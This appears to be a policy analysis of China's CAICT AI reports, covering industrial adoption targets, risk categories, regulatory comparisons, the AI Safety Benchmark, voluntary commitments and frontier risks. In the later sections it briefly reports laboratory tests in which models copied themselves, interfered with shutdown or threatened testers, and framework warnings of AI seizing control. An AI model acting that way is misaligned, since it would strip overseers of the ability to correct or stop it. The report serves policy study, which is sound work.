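Local governments have also set targets ahead of the national schedule. Chongqing's action plan of December 2025 aims for over 70% by 2026 and over 80% by 2027. The city's later plan, 重庆市人民政府's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), matches the national target of over 90% for 2030. When officials compete over a loosely defined rate, outsiders will need to check their reports of success.

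In January 2026, MIIT (2026) and seven other bodies published a separate policy that deals directly with factories, the *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*. According to CSET's translation, they plan to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises. That should produce many more examples of AI in production, though these would again be hand-picked.

There seems to be no independent survey from 2026 of how many Chinese factories use large models in production. A good survey would ask a random sample of companies the same questions each year and include those that had tried a model and given up. Without one, CAICT's cases remain the best evidence that the use of large models in production is catching up.

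Official emphasis on diffusion, at least, has grown. In the summer of 2026 the Politburo called for deeper implementation of AI Plus, as *Economic Daily* reported in *人工智能扎根千行百业* (2026). In October CAICT and its industry alliance, AIIA, chose "accelerated diffusion" (加速扩散) as the theme of the year in *2026人工智能产业十大关键词报告*, their annual list of ten keywords. They argued that the industry had previously concentrated on the upper limit of AI's abilities, and that it now also mattered whether those abilities could spread at an affordable cost and in a trustworthy way.

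The keywords, which Qilu Net listed in *十大关键词发布* (2026), range more widely than the theme:

- model self-evolution
- agent engineering
- agent devices
- training embodied AI in real settings
- joint development of chips and models
- high-value AI applications
- AI-driven automated laboratories
- high-quality token services
- safety risks of frontier models
- openness and broad access

CAICT chose them through expert surveys, counts of prominent events and its own research, so they reflect what the industry was discussing rather than how widely it had adopted AI. Its revenue figures for 2025 suggest a boom in infrastructure more than in applications. But revenue can understate the spread of AI when prices are falling, because companies may use far more of it while paying only a little more.

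## Which risks does the report see, and what governance does it propose?

CAICT separates risks that arise within an AI system (自身安全) from risks that follow from its use (衍生安全).

CAICT begins its account of risks inside the AI system with ordinary computer security, because criminals can attack an AI service's servers like any others. Other weaknesses are specific to AI. Large neural networks are so complicated that nobody can prove in advance how they will behave, and they sometimes make things up. The software that runs them can also have flaws. CAICT cites reports that hackers exploited one in Ray, an open-source AI framework, to attack thousands of servers and hijack computing power worth more than $1 billion. And if people label training data inaccurately or inconsistently, the model learns their mistakes.

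Risks from use arise when people manage a system badly, misuse it or attack it. CAICT sorts these risks by who is harmed. For individuals and organisations, it cites criminals in China who used AI to imitate faces and voices in frauds involving up to about a million yuan. For states and societies, it cites the Israeli army's use of AI in striking more than 11,000 targets in Gaza. For humanity as a whole, it cites the environmental impact of training. By its figures, training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and produced 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

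This division helps a company decide who should fix what, but the two groups are often stages of the same problem. For example, a hallucination is a fault in the model, and it does harm when a doctor relies on it. CAICT makes a similar point in *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a companion report on risk management from the same month, which describes how risks within a system extend outwards as people interact with it.

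### One sentence on extreme risk

CAICT devotes one sentence to extreme risk, saying that frontier models may in future cause uncontrollable dangers in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. It adds that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has repeatedly warned of serious unintended consequences from AI and compared it to nuclear weapons. It doesn't explain how a model might help someone make a weapon or what would reduce the danger, and it goes into more detail about GPT-3's electricity use.

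Nor does it discuss models that pursue goals of their own. Job losses appear only in a list at the start of the chapter.

The companion report covers both jobs and weapons more fully. It cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will affect, though not necessarily eliminate, 40% of jobs worldwide. It also says that OpenAI acknowledged a top-level risk of its o1 model being misused in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear matters. That is misleading, because OpenAI rated the risk "medium", the highest rating it had given any model until then.

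China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, had already published a risk framework on 9 September 2024, as Xinhua's *China releases security governance framework concerning AI* (2024) reported. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), now known as Framework 1.0, makes the same basic division as CAICT's report, but it also sorts the risks from use by where they occur: in cyberspace, in the real world, in people's thinking and in ethics.

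TC260 warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It wants developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training sets and to trace how customers use their systems. Among the ethical risks, it includes the possibility that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. It also lists foreign export restrictions as a supply risk, a subject that CAICT avoided.

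The report mentions Framework 1.0, so CAICT knew about these warnings but left them out. Perhaps it thought an industry survey should cover problems companies already had. Anyone who relied on the 2024 report alone would underestimate how far official Chinese thinking about extreme risk had developed.

### Five approaches to regulation

CAICT compares five approaches and finds that governments everywhere are moving "from principles to practice".

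| Place | Approach, by CAICT's account | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | One law that grades AI by risk, from unacceptable to low | An AI Office, technical standards and a voluntary pact |
| United States | Industry self-regulation under a presidential order | Voluntary commitments by 16 companies, and federal guidelines for testing |
| United Kingdom | Light rules that favour innovation | Inspect, an open-source platform for testing models |
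| Singapore | Mild intervention through model frameworks | AI Verify and Moonshot, two sets of testing tools |
| China | Targeted rules for particular uses, plus ethics review | Safety assessments and filing |

Filing means registering a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to CAICT's companion report, the requirements for filing, safety assessment and ethics review apply to AI that could strongly influence public opinion or that affects health or public safety. Providers had filed 190 generative AI services by August 2024 and 252 by November. CAICT says the system sets a good example, but it doesn't say how many services the regulator rejected or made safer, so the numbers show only that companies were using the system.

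CAICT presents China's approach as showing the advantages of a "new whole-nation system" (新型举国体制), meaning state-led mobilisation, and doesn't discuss the weaknesses of any of the five approaches. The table also leaves out parts of the Chinese system. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), an outside review, also covers voluntary standards and local government, and counts national guidance among the areas with the most notable developments in 2024. In July 2024, for example, the Communist Party's Central Committee called for a system of AI safety supervision.

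The American entry was partly out of date when it appeared. CAICT lists California's SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, as an August 2024 measure that set standards for testing and enforcement. The legislature passed the bill that month, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, which CAICT doesn't mention. In January 2025 the new president, Donald Trump, revoked the order at the centre of CAICT's account and turned federal policy towards deregulation. CAICT noted this change in its 2025 report, along with the European Commission's withdrawal of a planned directive on liability for AI.

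### What the safety benchmark measures

CAICT launched the AI Safety Benchmark through its industry alliance, AIIA, in April 2024. CAICT says it assembled more than 500,000 test inputs on "bottom lines and red lines" (底线红线), social ethics and information leaks. The benchmark also checks whether a model's safeguards hold against deliberate attempts to get around them. By August CAICT had tested 25 open and closed models from China and abroad.

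CAICT says the tests gave it a first picture of the models' safety limits, but the report contains no scores and doesn't explain how CAICT weighs one kind of failure against another. This weighting matters because a model that gave unacceptable answers to 1% of 500,000 questions would fail 5,000 times, and those failures could be rude remarks or instructions for a crime.

The benchmark mainly concerns which questions a model will answer. CAICT describes no test of how much a model could help someone who got past its refusals. A model that answers every question about pathogens would do badly on refusals, but it would be little use to an attacker if its answers contained almost no real information. A more capable model that always refuses could be more dangerous, especially if its developer releases it openly, because users can retrain an open model to stop refusing. CAICT also mentions no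 tests for deception, self-copying or resistance to shutdown.

By January 2026 the benchmark had grown to over a million items, and more than 30 companies, research institutes and universities had helped build it. CAICT had added assessments of hallucination and actual harm in particular settings, as well as 15,000 items for models that write code. But the main subjects were still red lines, social ethics and data security.

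### Four proposals

In a governance outlook of about a page, CAICT proposes better methods for identifying risks, ongoing risk assessment and prevention, stronger technical testing, and open international cooperation. It sets no deadlines and specifies who should act only for cooperation, which it says China and the rest of the world should pursue together.

CAICT's companion report for companies is more practical. To identify risks, CAICT wants developers to examine their data, models, software and infrastructure, have one team attack the system while another defends it, and keep monitoring the system after release. Some risks are specific to one industry, so developers would also need help from people who know that industry, such as doctors or bankers.

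To assess a risk, a company would estimate how severe and how likely the harm is, compare that with what it considers acceptable, and rank the risk as high, medium or low. It could then avoid the risk, reduce it, insure against it or accept it. If a high-priority risk has a large effect in a particular use and the company can't reduce it soon, CAICT advises delaying or cancelling deployment. The annual report recommends that assessment also cover the supply chain and continue as the technology changes.

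This is sound advice for ordinary risks, but it works less well for extreme ones. If a system has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing 10 billion yuan of damage, the expected loss to society is 10 million yuan. A company with assets of 50 million yuan can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only 50,000 yuan. CAICT tells companies to count harm to society too, but the advice isn't binding.

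The report proposes testing for toxicity, robustness and fairness. Toxicity tests look for abusive or harmful output, and robustness tests check whether a model still works when its inputs are unusual or someone has tampered with them. Fairness tests compare results for different groups, because an overall average can hide differences between them. For example, if a system is right for 97% of a group that makes up 90% of its users and for 77% of everyone else, its overall accuracy is 95%.

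Laboratories and testing bodies such as CAICT would have to build these tests, and standards committees would have to agree on what counts as a pass. The national AI standards guide of June 2024 already planned standards for testing robustness, reliability, fairness and explainability.

CAICT wants international cooperation to include joint research on basic theory and shared technology, wider use of technical standards, and more exchanges. Researchers and standards bodies could do much of this, but governments would have to decide which test results and technical details to share.

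CAICT doesn't propose pauses in development, licences for developers or capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. It knew about such ideas, since the companion report describes how 16 companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to set risk thresholds and to suspend development and deployment if the risks became too great.

CAICT argues that industry should take on more of the governance of AI because laws take a long time to write, AI products cross borders, and many firms contribute to each system. These are good reasons for companies to help write the rules and build the tests, but weaker reasons for letting a company decide alone whether its own model is safe enough.

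### Voluntary commitments and a second framework

In December 2024 CAICT also published a set of AI Safety Commitments through AIIA. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, the commitments cover safety teams, model testing, data protection, secure infrastructure, transparency and safety research. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent were among the signatories.

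The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered the commitments particularly significant because few Chinese companies had joined the Seoul commitments, although the organisers had approached them. By January 2026, CAICT counted 22 signatories. Eighteen companies had disclosed what they were doing to meet their commitments.

In July 2025 CAICT and several partners presented an expanded version in Shanghai. The text, republished by Secrss (2025), adds international cooperation and a promise to guard against the misuse of AI in "frontier fields". Signatories also agree to set their own risk baselines and have specialists test models before release. But the text doesn't specify what a company must do if a model crosses its baseline, and the frontier promise covers people misusing AI, not AI acting on its own. CAICT planned to follow up through disclosure and testing.

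TC260 published Framework 2.0 in September 2025. It keeps the structure of the first version but refines the risk categories and adds principles for grading risks, according to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025), a summary by SESEC, a European standards project in China. Grading was a useful addition because Framework 1.0 had listed copyright infringement and a machine takeover with no indication of which deserved more effort. The official aims include "trustworthy, and controllable" AI and cross-border cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* (2025).

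### Frontier risks in the 2025 report

In January 2026 CAICT reclassified risks as either present or frontier. It listed self-copying, resistance to shutdown, and deception and coercion as frontier risks. It based the list on laboratory tests in which some models copied themselves, interfered with attempts to switch them off or threatened the people testing them.

All of these concern how a model itself behaves, which the 2024 report had hardly considered. CAICT also now says that AI safety is difficult even in theory, so the aim should be to operate safely despite remaining risks. It wants tests that examine a model's internal workings, and it calls for holding a safety bottom line "at the physical level" (物理层面) and guarding against loss of control. CAICT doesn't explain the physical bottom line, which may mean something like an off switch that the model can't reach.

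### Rules and proposals in 2026

Chinese regulators have kept writing rules for particular uses. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a July report from Fudan University, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) describe separate rules or standards for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI, services that imitate human interaction, and agents. CAICT's January summary of Chinese law did not mention rules for human-like services or agents. Rules on labelling AI-generated content, which were only a draft in the 2024 report, were final by then.

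China has proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, aimed especially at developing countries. The United Nations held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, where delegates discussed the work of a new 40-member scientific panel. Yao and colleagues want governments to agree on red lines against intolerable risks, including loss of control over highly autonomous systems and AI attacks on power grids or financial systems. They would let countries differ on issues such as jobs and privacy, and would begin with small technical agreements, for example on evaluation tools. These are scholars' proposals, not government policy. They also observe that recent international summits have shifted attention from safety to development.

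### Has practice followed concern?

There is good evidence that CAICT's concern has deepened. Within 13 months, it went from writing one sentence on extreme risk to treating frontier risks as one of two main categories. Chinese researchers are doing some of the relevant work. A Fudan team ran the self-copying tests that CAICT cites.

Practice seems to have changed less. The binding rules that CAICT describes mostly concern services for the public and the content they produce. CAICT cites AIIA's benchmark as its example of company testing for content safety, and Anthropic, an American company, as its example of testing whether models have reached dangerous levels of ability. Even the planned industry standard for safety benchmarks was still waiting for formal approval as a project in January 2026.

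CAICT's choice of example doesn't prove that no Chinese company runs such tests, since some may run them without publishing the results. Still, the public record supports the view that official concern about frontier risks has grown faster than the means to address them. That view would need revising if AIIA or a regulator published test results on weapons-related abilities or self-copying and said which results would stop a model's release.
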